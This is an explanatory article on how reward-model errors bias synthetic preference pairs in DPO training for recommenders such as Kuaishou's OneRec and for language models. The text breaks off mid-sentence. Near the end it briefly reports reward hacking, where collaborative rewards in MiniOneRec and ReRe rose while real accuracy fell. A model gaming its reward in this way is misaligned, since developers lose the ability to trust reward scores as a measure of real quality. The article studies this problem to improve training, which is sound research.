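# Reward-model bias in preference training on synthetic pairs

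## Why a reward model answers in place of users

Preference training is a late stage in building recommender systems and language models. Developers take a model that already produces plausible output, called the policy, and fine-tune it on preference pairs. Each pair has two candidates for the same user or prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected, and the training makes the policy more likely to produce the preferred one. In the original method people mark the pairs, but increasingly a second model, the reward model, does it. The reward model has learned from recorded responses or judgements. It scores both candidates, and the higher-scoring one is marked preferred, which produces a synthetic pair. If the reward model scores wrongly, the policy trains on the mistake as it would on a user's real choice.

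Developers of recommenders turned to reward models because they had no comparisons from users to train on. When someone opens Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, the app sends one batch of videos, typically five to ten. The user watches some, swipes past others and perhaps likes one. The log records the response to that batch, but not how the user would have responded to a different one. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes Kuaishou's recommender for generating whole batches with a single model, identifies this as the obstacle to preference training. Because the platform can display results only once per request, it cannot collect a positive and a negative example together. Sending a second batch a minute later would not help much, since the user would already have seen the first.

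Gathering more responses by experimenting on live users is slow and expensive, and a bad experimental recommendation affects a real person, as Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems*. Historical logs can't replace these experiments, because each user has responded to only a small number of the available items. A model that predicts the missing responses is therefore appealing. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) describes a simple version, which replaces an item in a logged viewing sequence with one the user never saw and has a "user simulator" predict the feedback.

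OneRec's reward model does the same job for whole batches. It takes a user and a batch and produces four estimates: how long the user will watch, and how likely the user is to view, to follow an account and to like. It is trained to match the logged responses to batches that Kuaishou showed users. It can then score any batch, and OneRec builds its pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of many candidates. No user compares two batches. The reward model learns from users' responses to single batches, and the software makes the comparison using predicted responses.

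Developers of language models, by contrast, can show a person two answers and ask which is better. They use machine judges mainly because people cost more. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of an AI label at about 6 cents and a human one at 67 cents, excluding expenses such as training the annotators. The gap has since widened. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.30 dollars for a human-labelled pair, against roughly 1 cent for a synthetic pair in a helpfulness task and 2 cents in summarisation. The human figure is an estimate of the cost of commissioning such data, based on an older crowdwork project. At those prices, 1,000 dollars buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

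The two fields overlap in some cases. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a conversational recommender that uses real feedback where it exists and otherwise has a group of language-model judges infer the preferred and rejected items. Still, the difference in motive matters in practice, because a language-model developer who doubts the machine judge can pay people to mark the same pairs and count the disagreements, while Kuaishou cannot do that for two batches for the same request.

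### From scores to a training loss

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the context (a user with a viewing history, or a prompt), $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two candidates, and $r(x,y)$ for a candidate's score. The probability that $y_1$ wins the comparison is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

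The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two candidates' scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of three gives 95. Because only the difference matters, the reward model's errors damage a user's pairs when they favour one candidate over the other. Overestimating every candidate for that user by the same amount does no damage.

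Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate stage of reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* with this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

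| Symbol | In a language model | In a recommender such as OneRec |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | the prompt | the user's viewing history |
| $y_w$, $y_l$ | preferred and rejected answer | preferred and rejected batch of videos |
| $\mathcal{D}$ | the collection of preference pairs | the same |
| $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces $y$ given $x$ | the same |
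| $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ | the same probability under the reference model, usually the policy as it stood before preference training | the policy from the previous round |
| $\beta$ | a positive number that sets how strongly the loss holds the policy near the reference model | the same |

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on one candidate. Before the first update the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred candidate and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls only to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Banerjee and colleagues used. A small $\beta$ therefore leaves the policy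 considerable room to move further from the reference model.

Recommender researchers have adopted the notation almost unchanged. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) replaces the prompt with a user and the answer with a video, and adds that a fixed reference model is poorly suited to continuous online training.

Rafailov and colleagues assumed human labellers whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for some hidden score. The DPO loss does not test this assumption, because its only inputs from the labelling are two candidates and their order, with no record of who or what ranked them or how far apart their scores were. The policy that minimises the loss best fits the labels, whether or not they are correct.

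### Label bias and simulator bias

A reward model's score can go wrong in two places. Let $v$ stand for what a candidate is worth to the user, $a$ for the response the platform would record, on average, if it showed the candidate, and $\hat r$ for the response the reward model predicts. Then

$$\hat r - v \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat r - a)}_{\text{simulator bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{(a - v)}_{\text{label bias}}.$$

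This is an accounting exercise, and it assumes that minutes of watching and the worth of an evening can be measured on the same scale, which they don't really share. It does separate two faults that are easy to confuse.

Label bias is the systematic difference between the recorded response and what the user values. For example, a viewer watches all of a clip about a trick for removing stains because the trick is held back until the last five seconds. The trick is to use soap, and the viewer feels cheated. The log records a complete view, so even a reward model that predicts this viewer's watch time to the second will score the clip far too high.

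Simulator bias is the systematic difference between the predicted response and the real one. Suppose a woman has watched dozens of one-minute pasta recipes. The reward model predicts from that record that she and others like her will also sit through long documentaries about flour mills, but when one appears, she swipes it away after two seconds. Watch time may be a good measure of what she likes, but the model predicted it wrongly.

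Simulator bias and label bias require different evidence. An online A/B test, which compares two systems on randomly divided live users, can expose simulator bias because it collects real responses. Kuaishou's test of OneRec, for example, found 1.68 per cent more total watch time than under the system it was to replace. But a test that measures only watch time cannot reveal label bias, because everyone who watches the stain clip adds to the total. The two biases can also offset each other. If a reward model underestimates how long people watch such clips, its error benefits users, and a more accurate reward model would serve them worse.

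The same split applies to text. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) define one function for the probability that a human prefers the first of two answers and another for the probability that the AI judge does. They call any difference between the two bias. This is simulator bias, with a rater in place of the viewer. They note that judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in the first position, and answers from models similar to themselves. Their framework doesn't cover label bias because it takes the human label as the truth.

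Yet human labels can be badly biased too. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit scores. A comment counts as preferred if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. But people upvote jokes, visible comments and whatever suits the forum's customs, as well as helpful advice. The resulting models did worse on helpfulness than models without this training in all three model families tested. This may be partly because forum comments do not read like an assistant's answers. Restricting the topics and filtering by score still left the models behind those trained on better human data, which suggests that the votes themselves are a problem.

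### Why more pairs do not average the error out

Human-labelled pairs are noisy. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers independently judged the same 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80 per cent for helpfulness but only 60 per cent for summarisation. The effect of labelling errors on training depends on whether they are independent of one another.

Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and careless marking reverses 40 per cent of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A drops from 70 to 54 per cent. This is a much weaker signal, but most labels still favour A, and with enough pairs a policy will learn that preference. Xia and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a task of writing positive film reviews, using a language model in place of people to supply the "correct" labels. They reversed 40 per cent of the labels at random, then restored the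 correct label for a fifth of the pairs, which left about a third of the labels wrong. Ordinary DPO on this mixture still beat its starting model, already fine-tuned to write film reviews, in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 96 per cent for DPO on entirely correct labels. However, random reversal is a mild kind of error, and the experiment provides little evidence about a judge that errs in the same direction every time.

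A reward model is a fixed function, so it always ranks the same two candidates in the same order for the same user. If it overrates long documentaries for people who watch recipes, it does so consistently across the training pairs, and the policy learns the error as a pattern. Adding pairs makes the policy match the reward model's ordering more exactly, mistakes included. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) draws the same contrast for testing models, between human evaluation, which is unbiased but noisy when the sample is small, and evaluation by a reward model or a language model, which is biased.

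Machine judges' verdicts are somewhat random, but developers can remove this randomness. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 verdicts from their labelling judge on every pair, shuffling the order of the two answers, and took the majority. On average, 92 per cent of the verdicts on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, as did 88 per cent in summarisation. Shuffling deals with a bias towards whichever answer comes first, but taking more votes does not remove a bias towards long answers. The researchers warn that a consistent judge need not reflect human preferences.

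*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compares a machine judge's labels with human votes on 155,577 pairs from Arena, a site where visitors choose between two chatbot answers. The judge's label matched the visitor's 68 per cent of the time. The other 32 per cent cannot all be attributed to the judge's bias, because some visitors vote carelessly and others have different tastes. The agreement rate does not show how much of the disagreement comes from bias, and only the systematic part would remain in a larger dataset.

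Human annotators share biases too. They tend to reward an assertive tone and a polished style, and using a thousand annotators who all do so will not cancel out the bias. A reward model therefore differs from them in degree, though the difference is large. A pool of annotators includes some who are unimpressed by polish, and a developer can notice their disagreement in the data, whereas a single reward model judging every pair produces no such disagreement. Xia and colleagues argue that simply mixing a few human labels into a large synthetic set does not, in general, correct the bias.

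The budget experiment in *Human or Synthetic?* is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Synthetic pairs gave most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Results then levelled off, and Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794 when the budget rose to 1,000 dollars. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the synthetic data limited the results. But one small model wrote all the synthetic conversations and one judge marked them, so the plateau could be explained equally well by repetitive text or consistent misjudgement. Synthetic pairs were still the better buy on a small budget. Wherever the researchers spent the same amount on both kinds of helpfulness data, the synthetic pairs did at least as well as the human ones. Human data did better on helpfulness only at 13,000 dollars, and only for two of the three models.

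## How the pairs are made from the best and worst candidates

In OneRec, Deng and colleagues pair the highest-scoring session, or batch of videos, for a user with the lowest-scoring one. Before preference training, the policy learns to imitate good sessions from Kuaishou's logs, such as those in which the user watched at least five videos or liked, saved or shared something. It generates a session one code at a time, with three codes for each video, much as a language model generates tokens. Both sessions in a pair come from this policy's output, so the policy was fairly likely to produce even the rejected one.

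### The reward model and the pair-making algorithm

The reward model starts by comparing each video in a session with the user's viewing history. It then combines information across the videos, which lets it allow for, say, a fourth cooking clip in a row. Four small networks turn the result into the estimates for watch time, views, follows and likes. Each estimate lies between 0 and 1, and training compares it with the logged response using binary cross-entropy:

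$$\ell = -\big[\,y\log \hat r+(1-y)\log(1-\hat r)\,\big].$$

Here $y$ is the recorded response and $\hat r$ is the estimate. If the user liked something in the session, $y=1$, so an estimate of 10 per cent gives a loss of 2.30 and an estimate of 50 per cent gives 0.69. The total loss is the sum over the four outputs. Watch time is not a yes-or-no event, so the developers must have rescaled it, but Deng and colleagues do not explain how.

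This loss measures the reward model's accuracy on single sessions across all users, but the algorithm needs the model to rank sessions for one user. Some people watch for an hour and others for three minutes, and a reward model can reduce its loss a great deal just by distinguishing between these people. That doesn't help it choose between two sessions for the same person, so a low loss on the logs is weak evidence that the pairs are right.

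Once the reward model is trained, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. For a random 1 per cent of the training samples, the policy generates 128 candidate sessions for the user by beam search, a method that looks for the most probable sequences.
2. The reward model scores all 128.
3. The highest-scoring session becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The algorithm discards the other 126.
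4. Training adds the DPO loss on this pair to the ordinary loss for predicting the next code, giving $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$. The other 99 per cent of samples use only the first term.
5. The updated policy generates the candidates for the next round, and serves as the reference model there.

Step 3 needs a single score for each session, but Deng and colleagues don't say how to combine the four estimates. If watch time dominates the combined score, errors in the pairs will come mostly from errors in predicted watch time, however good the estimates of likes are.

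The researchers also varied the share of samples used for preference training from 1 to 5 per cent. Generating candidates for 5 per cent takes five times as much GPU capacity as for 1 per cent, but it improved performance little, because at 1 per cent the policy reached, on average, 95 per cent of the best performance observed. They measured performance by the reward model's own scores, so the result shows that a few pairs are enough to move the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Keeping the share at 1 per cent saves computing, but there is little reason to expect it to limit the damage from wrong scores. Depending on the weight $\lambda$, 1 per cent of the samples can also have far more than 1 per cent of the influence on training.

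### Other recipes

Selecting pairs by score was already common for language models. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) drew 64 answers to each prompt and cut them to eight by a random procedure guided by a reward model. The reward model helped to approximate the policy that training is meant to produce. One reading of DPO calls for pairs drawn from that policy, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. The 2023 paper also warned that an earlier method, which ranked candidates by tournament, biased the pairs towards high-scoring text.

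In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) paired the best of 64 answers with the worst. They used the pairs to train a better reward model, which then guided the policy. In summarising Reddit posts, a reward model trained on half of the available human data agreed with held-out human judgements 70.9 per cent of the time. Adding synthetic pairs made from two random answers lowered this to 70.2 per cent, while adding best-against-worst pairs raised it to 72.5 per cent. GPT-4 judged the labels more accurate as the number of candidates grew, and the researchers saw no reward hacking at up to 64 candidates.

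They also proved that if the reward model's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, then with enough candidates the best-against-worst pair is in the right order with a probability of at least $1-2\epsilon$. But this error limit has to hold for every possible pair, so if the reward model is off by 0.3 on a few odd answers, the guarantee drops to 40 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss. Odd answers are also more likely to turn up in a large pool.

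DPO4Rec applies the same selection rule to text about a user's tastes. In *Direct Preference Optimization for LLM-Enhanced Recommendation Systems*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write ten descriptions of what each user likes, based on the user's history. A conventional recommender ranked items for that user with each description as an extra input. Each description was scored by the accuracy of the resulting ranking, measured for example by NDCG, which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top. The highest- and lowest-scoring descriptions formed a DPO pair for training the language model.

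This score depends on what users actually clicked or rated, so it avoids some of the guesswork in OneRec's. It is still a noisy measure of a description's quality, since a poor description can win when the recommender happens to rank the right films first. The gains were modest. On the MovieLens film ratings, with one of the three recommenders tested, NDCG was 0.771 without descriptions, 0.776 with an earlier method that adds text but no preference training, and 0.779 with DPO4Rec. On a much smaller set of beauty products, the earlier method scored 0.827 and DPO4Rec scored 0.845. Results generally improved as the number of descriptions rose from 5 to 15, but Sun and colleagues used 10 to save time. Performance peaked at two rounds of training and fell in the third, which they attributed to overfitting.

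### Why the extremes contain so much error

Suppose that a candidate's score is its quality plus the reward model's error. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and normally distributed across one user's candidates, with standard deviations $q$ and $e$. A candidate with a high score may be good, or overrated, or some of each. On average, the error accounts for this fraction of the distance between a candidate's score and the mean:

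$$\frac{e^2}{q^2+e^2}.$$

The algorithm picks the best and worst candidates by score alone, so the same fraction applies to the gap between their scores. With $q=1$ and $e=0.5$, error makes up 20 per cent of the gap. If the candidates are more alike in quality, with $q=0.5$ and the same reward model, error makes up half of the gap.

The number of candidates affects the size of the gap but not the fraction. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of 8 independent draws is 2.85 standard deviations, and for 128 draws it is 5.19.

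| | 8 candidates | 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap, $q=1$, $e=0.5$ | 3.18 | 5.80 |
| of which error | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Score gap, $q=0.5$, $e=0.5$ | 2.01 | 3.67 |
| of which error | 1.01 | 1.83 |

Going from 8 candidates to 128 therefore makes the error gap 82 per cent larger. The problem may well be worse with real errors. If a reward model is slightly wrong about most candidates and very wrong about a few, a bigger pool is more likely to include one of those few, and the error's share of the gap then grows too.

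Most of the pairs are still in the right order. With $q$ and $e$ both at 0.5, the reward model ranks two random candidates correctly 75 per cent of the time. It ranks the best and worst of 8 correctly about 96 per cent of the time, and the best and worst of 128 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This fits the rise in label accuracy that Pace and colleagues found. Checking whether people agree with the labels would therefore miss most of the problem.

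The policy learns from every difference between the two candidates. The reward model in the earlier example overrates long documentaries for people who watch pasta recipes, so its top session out of 128 will tend to contain a documentary about flour mills and its bottom session will not. The top session may be better because of its other four videos, but the policy also learns to add the documentary.

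Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 pairs, each made from the best and worst of five language-model answers. Depending on the model that wrote the answers, only 38 to 43 per cent of the differences favoured the preferred answer on a relevant quality such as helpfulness or truthfulness. The rest concerned irrelevant features such as tone, or favoured the rejected answer. In the case they studied most closely, DPO changed the policy's answers in a similar mix of ways. These percentages are rough, since a language model named the differences and the list of relevant qualities came from the reward model's categories. Still, they suggest that much of what the policy learns from best-against-worst pairs is unwanted.

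### What beam search changes

OneRec generates its candidates with beam search, which builds sessions one code at a time and keeps only the 128 most probable partial sessions at each step. The candidates are therefore not independent draws, and they often share an opening. Two candidates might have the same first four videos and differ only in the fifth. The reward model's errors on the four shared videos then largely cancel out in the difference between their scores.

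The formula still holds if $q$ and $e$ describe only the variation among one user's candidates, but the overlap between candidates can raise or lower the error's share. With $q=1$ and $e=0.5$, as before, the share is 20 per cent. If the overlap removes three quarters of the variance in quality and none of the variance in error, the share rises to 50 per cent. This could happen when the sessions are about equally good and the reward model reacts to trivial differences between them. If the overlap instead removes three quarters of the variance in error and none of the variance in quality, the share falls to 6 per cent. This is plausible when the reward model's main fault is overrating all cooking videos for this user and every candidate contains many of them.

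Deng and colleagues do not report either spread, but they do report that the policy is far less certain about a video's first code, which places it in a broad cluster, than about its third, which is almost fixed once the first two are chosen. Candidates that differ are therefore likely to contain different kinds of video, not just near-duplicates. But 128 overlapping sessions vary less than 128 independent ones, so the gaps in the table are probably too large for OneRec.

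### Less extreme pairs and fewer candidates

The most direct fix is to stop pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) computed the mean and standard deviation of the reward scores for each prompt. They then selected the highest-scoring answer, the lowest-scoring answer, and the answers nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven answers. They repeated part of the experiment for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 answers per prompt. The results below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of instruction following.

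| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| highest of 5 | lowest of 5 | 45.23 |
| highest of 400 | lowest of 400 | 42.01 |
| highest of 400 | 2 s.d. below the mean | 49.09 |
| highest of 400 | the mean | 48.21 |
| highest of 400 | 2 s.d. above the mean | 28.42 |
| 2 s.d. above the mean | lowest of 400 | 39.35 |
| 2 s.d. above the mean | 2 s.d. below the mean | 50.71 |

Replacing the lowest-scoring answer with a poor but not the worst one raised the win rate by 7 points. Replacing the highest-scoring answer as well added only 1.6 points, and replacing the highest while keeping the lowest lowered the win rate. The calculation above treats the two ends alike, so it cannot explain this difference. One possibility is that the worst of 400 answers is often obviously broken, and learning to avoid it teaches the policy little about ordinary answers. The training loss fits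 this explanation, since it was lowest for the pairs of highest and lowest, which means the policy could tell those apart most easily.

Xiao and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that a large score gap saturates the DPO loss, so the policy stops learning anything useful from the pair. The gap grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ is the number of answers. This approximation overstates the gap at these sizes, giving 6.2 standard deviations for 128 answers instead of 5.2. A more serious problem is that the DPO loss uses only the order of the two answers, so a wide score gap can saturate it only if such pairs are also easier for the policy to separate.

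The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Xiao and colleagues quote an earlier published DPO run that reached 48.2 per cent with the ordinary rule and five answers per prompt, while their own run with five answers reached 45.2 per cent. Their run with 400 answers reached 49.1 per cent, which is only 0.9 points above the earlier run despite generating 80 times as many answers.

Generating fewer candidates also helps, up to a point. Under the ordinary rule, the win rate for the same model was 31.9 per cent with 2 answers, 45.2 with 5, 46.9 with 20 and 43.0 with 60. With two answers, the pairs are too close for the reward model to judge, while with 60, pairing the extremes seems to do harm. OneRec's 128 candidates are on the declining side of this curve, though sessions of videos from a beam search may behave quite differently from independently sampled text.

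Some developers already use small pools. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes drawing four answers per prompt, pairing the best with the worst, and dropping any pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This filter addresses length bias, a known bias of machine judges, but not biases that are still unknown. *BEACON* (2025) uses a stopping rule to draw between 3 and 16 answers instead of the usual fixed 16, mainly to save computing.

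### Margins and second opinions

A developer can also set a minimum score gap and discard the pairs that fall below it. Pace and colleagues kept only the pairs their reward model was most confident about, and the new reward model improved further. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that a model learns little from pairs with narrow gaps (the 28 per cent in the table). A threshold is useful when users differ in how varied their candidates are. In the earlier calculation with 128 candidates, the expected gap was 5.80 for the varied candidates and 3.67 for the similar ones, so a threshold of 4.5 would remove nearly all of the pairs from the similar candidates, where half the gap is error.

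But a threshold fails when the reward model's accuracy varies between users. For a user whose candidates are similar ($q=0.5$) and about whom the reward model is badly wrong ($e=1$), the expected gap is 5.80, the same as for the user with $q=1$ and $e=0.5$. The threshold therefore keeps both, even though error makes up 80 per cent of the gap for the first user and 20 per cent for the second.

Huang and Goyal therefore divide the margin by a measure of how different the two answers are. This measure is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other plus the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores well if a small change in the text produces a large change in the reward. If both answers are equally long and equally polished, the reward model's bias toward length and polish cannot give them different rewards.

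Choosing pairs this way from the same five answers raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 22.8 to 24.8 per cent. The rate for Llama-2-7B stayed at 22.4 per cent, and its Arena-Hard result fell slightly. Choosing the most similar pairs without considering the reward margin lowered the Llama-2 win rate to 14.8 per cent, so the method still depends heavily on the reward model being right. The share of desirable differences in the training pairs rose only from 43.3 to 44.8 per cent for Llama-3.2. A language model judged these benchmarks, so any bias it shares with the reward model would not show up in the results.

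Another approach is to check the reward model's margin against a second measure. *Less is More* (2025) uses an implicit margin, which is how much more a small DPO-trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than its reference model does. The method gives low priority to any pair for which either margin is low. The two margins correlated only weakly, whereas implicit margins from models of one and three billion parameters agreed closely. A second margin therefore adds little if it comes from a similar model, and the same caution applies to averaging several similar reward models.

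Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the opposite rule in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* They select pairs with a large margin from the reward model and a small implicit margin in the policy, reasoning that the policy still has most to learn from these pairs. They report better results than with existing selection measures. Yet when the reward model and the policy disagree on a pair, the reward model may equally be wrong. *Less is More* would be right to exclude such pairs, but the two margins alone are not enough to identify them.

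Settling it requires a label from another source. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, proposes a method that looks for pairs unlike those already in the data, where the reward model is least certain, and obtains a new preference label for each. In the theory, an oracle that knows the true preference supplies the label. Paid annotators could do this in practice for text, but not for OneRec's sessions.

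## What the reward model gets wrong about items users have not seen

Nearly all the sessions that OneRec's reward model scores during preference training are new, so it has to extrapolate from the logs. The logs are a poor basis for this because they cover only what an earlier recommender showed, which is not a random sample of what people might watch. If that recommender never showed woodworking videos to people who watch pasta recipes, the logs contain no evidence of whether those people would enjoy them. Researchers call the resulting distortion exposure bias. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (2019) describes the same problem for any recommender trained against a user model built from earlier systems' logs.

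Users' own choices skew the data further. *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020) compares two sets of ratings from Yahoo! R3, a public music dataset. Fives made up 24.6 per cent of the ratings users gave during normal use, but only 2.6 per cent of those they gave to songs picked at random. People mostly rate what they like, so a model trained on the ordinary ratings will greatly overestimate how much a user would like a random song. Short-video logs probably have a similar slant, even though nobody rates anything, because the earlier recommender picked videos it predicted each user would watch. The reward model is therefore trained on many good matches and few bad ones.

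The reward model's overestimation distorts the preference pairs only when the size of the overestimate differs between one user's candidates, for example when the model scores familiar videos about right and unfamiliar ones far too high.

### Shown but not seen

A log can be misleading even about the videos it contains. If a user closes the app after the third video in a session, the lack of a like on the fifth isn't evidence that they disliked it.

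Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, handle this with a separate part of the reward model that estimates how far down a list the user gets. *ReAlign* is a method for putting a short list of candidates in order. At each position $j$, its reward model estimates the probability $h(j)$ that a user who has got that far will stop there. The probability of reaching position $t$, and the reward for the whole list, are then

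$$p(t)=\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}\big(1-h(j)\big), \qquad r=\sum_{t} p(t)\,v(t),$$

where $v(t)$ is the estimated value of the item at position $t$ if the user sees it. If one user in five leaves at each position, 41 per cent reach the fifth item, so it contributes 41 per cent of its value. Training for $v$ uses only the positions that the user reached, and the silence about the unseen fifth video no longer counts against it.

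On KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, replacing this component with an equal chance of reaching every position lowered NDCG from 0.855 to 0.834. Yan and Li found a smaller drop, to 0.849, when they merged the separate estimates for watch time, likes, follows and comments into one.

The logs don't record when a user stopped looking. Yan and Li infer it from play times, assuming the user left after the last play that reached a minimum length. This method can't distinguish someone who watched two videos and then swiped away the next three in disgust from someone who watched two and put the phone down. Training may therefore leave out some of the clearest dislikes in the data. The method also doesn't address items that the platform never showed.

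### Weighting each record by its chance of being in the log

The standard correction for exposure bias is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity $p_{u,i}$ is the probability that the log contains user $u$'s response to item $i$. Each logged response counts in inverse proportion to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPS}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|\,|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\delta(\hat y_{u,i},\,y_{u,i})}{p_{u,i}}.$$

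The sum runs over the logged pairs $\mathcal{O}$, $\delta$ is the loss for predicting $\hat y$ when the response was $y$, and the fraction in front divides by the number of possible user-item pairs. A response with a 10 per cent chance of being logged counts ten times when it is logged, so on average it contributes its full loss. The expected weighted loss therefore equals the loss that a developer would compute from a complete record of every user's response to every item, as *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) shows.

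In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 200 are keen cooks. Half of the cooks would like a particular recipe video, as would one in twenty of the other 800 users, so the true like rate is 14 per cent. The earlier recommender showed the video to 80 per cent of the cooks and 5 per cent of the others.

| | Keen cooks | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Would like the video | 100 | 40 | 140 |
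| Saw the video | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Likes in the log | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| Weight per record | 1.25 | 20 | |
| Weighted likes | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The raw log gives 82 likes from 200 showings, a rate of 41 per cent, which is nearly three times the true rate. The weighted count recovers the true rate of 14 per cent, but it depends heavily on two likes from the second group, each of which moves the estimate by two percentage points.

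SOFA, the simulator that Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues built, first uses the weighted loss to predict the rating each user would give each item. It then generates clicks and skips from those predictions, and a recommender trains on the simulated responses over ten turns per user. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues judged SOFA by testing the resulting recommender on users' ratings of randomly chosen items. Earlier developers had judged simulators by how well they reproduced logged behaviour, which is a weak test because the log has the same gaps as the training data. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues found that bias in the logs made the resulting recommenders worse unless SOFA corrected for it.

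The evidence comes from two small catalogues: Yahoo! R3, which has 1,000 items, and Coat, a set of shopping ratings with 300 items and 290 users. In a follow-up, *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation*, Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2022) say these are the only public datasets they know of with the random ratings that such a test requires. They used SOFA, a corrected simulator, to check an earlier finding that the best recommender summarised a user's history with attention, which gives more weight to the more relevant parts. The finding held on Yahoo! R3, but on Coat attention did worse than averaging the history, so a conclusion drawn from a corrected simulator may not hold for another dataset.

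### When an item had almost no chance of appearing

Weighting works badly where OneRec needs it most. The variance of one record's contribution to the weighted loss is

$$\delta^2\,\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is $0.25\,\delta^2$ for a propensity of 80 per cent, $19\,\delta^2$ for 5 per cent and $999\,\delta^2$ for 0.1 per cent.

Suppose the earlier recommender had shown the recipe video to only 0.1 per cent of the people who aren't keen cooks. On average, fewer than one of the 800 would see it, and there is about a 4 per cent chance that the log would contain a like from any of them. Without such a like, the estimated rate comes only from the cooks and is around 10 per cent. When a like does appear, it counts 1,000 times and raises the estimate to about 110 per cent, which is impossible. The average over many such logs is still the correct 14 per cent, but a developer has only one log, and nearly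 every log gives an estimate that is too low or far too high.

If an item's propensity is zero, the average is wrong too, because there is no record of the item to weight. A recommender that always shows its top-scoring videos gives most of the catalogue a propensity of zero for any one user.

*A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) lists variance and sparse data among the weaknesses of propensity weighting that later methods try to fix, and cites "doubly robust" estimators among those methods. These estimators take a model's prediction for every user and item and correct it using the weighted records. They reduce the variance considerably when the predictions are good. But where the log has no records, the prediction stays uncorrected, just as it was with the reward model alone.

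Scoring whole sessions makes the problem worse. If each of five videos independently had a 10 per cent chance of being in the session, the chance of all five appearing together was 1 in 100,000. The cross-entropy loss of OneRec's reward model contains no propensity weights, and weighting such a session by the inverse of its chance, 100,000, would hardly improve the loss. A developer could weight individual videos instead, but would lose the information about how videos work together, which is the reason for scoring sessions.

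### An item's average score and the user's own taste

Weighting can't recover the missing responses, so it matters what mistakes the reward model makes when it extrapolates. Some of the best evidence comes from rewards based on collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's taste from the behaviour of people with similar histories. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier warnings about such rewards. MiniOneRec, an open-source system similar to OneRec, became less accurate when it used one, and its developers suspected reward hacking. In ReRe, another recommender built on a language model, the reward rose during training while accuracy declined. Both teams settled on rewards based mainly on whether the generated item matched the user's real next item.

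Li and colleagues set out to find which part of the score was responsible. They split the score for user $u$ and item $i$ into

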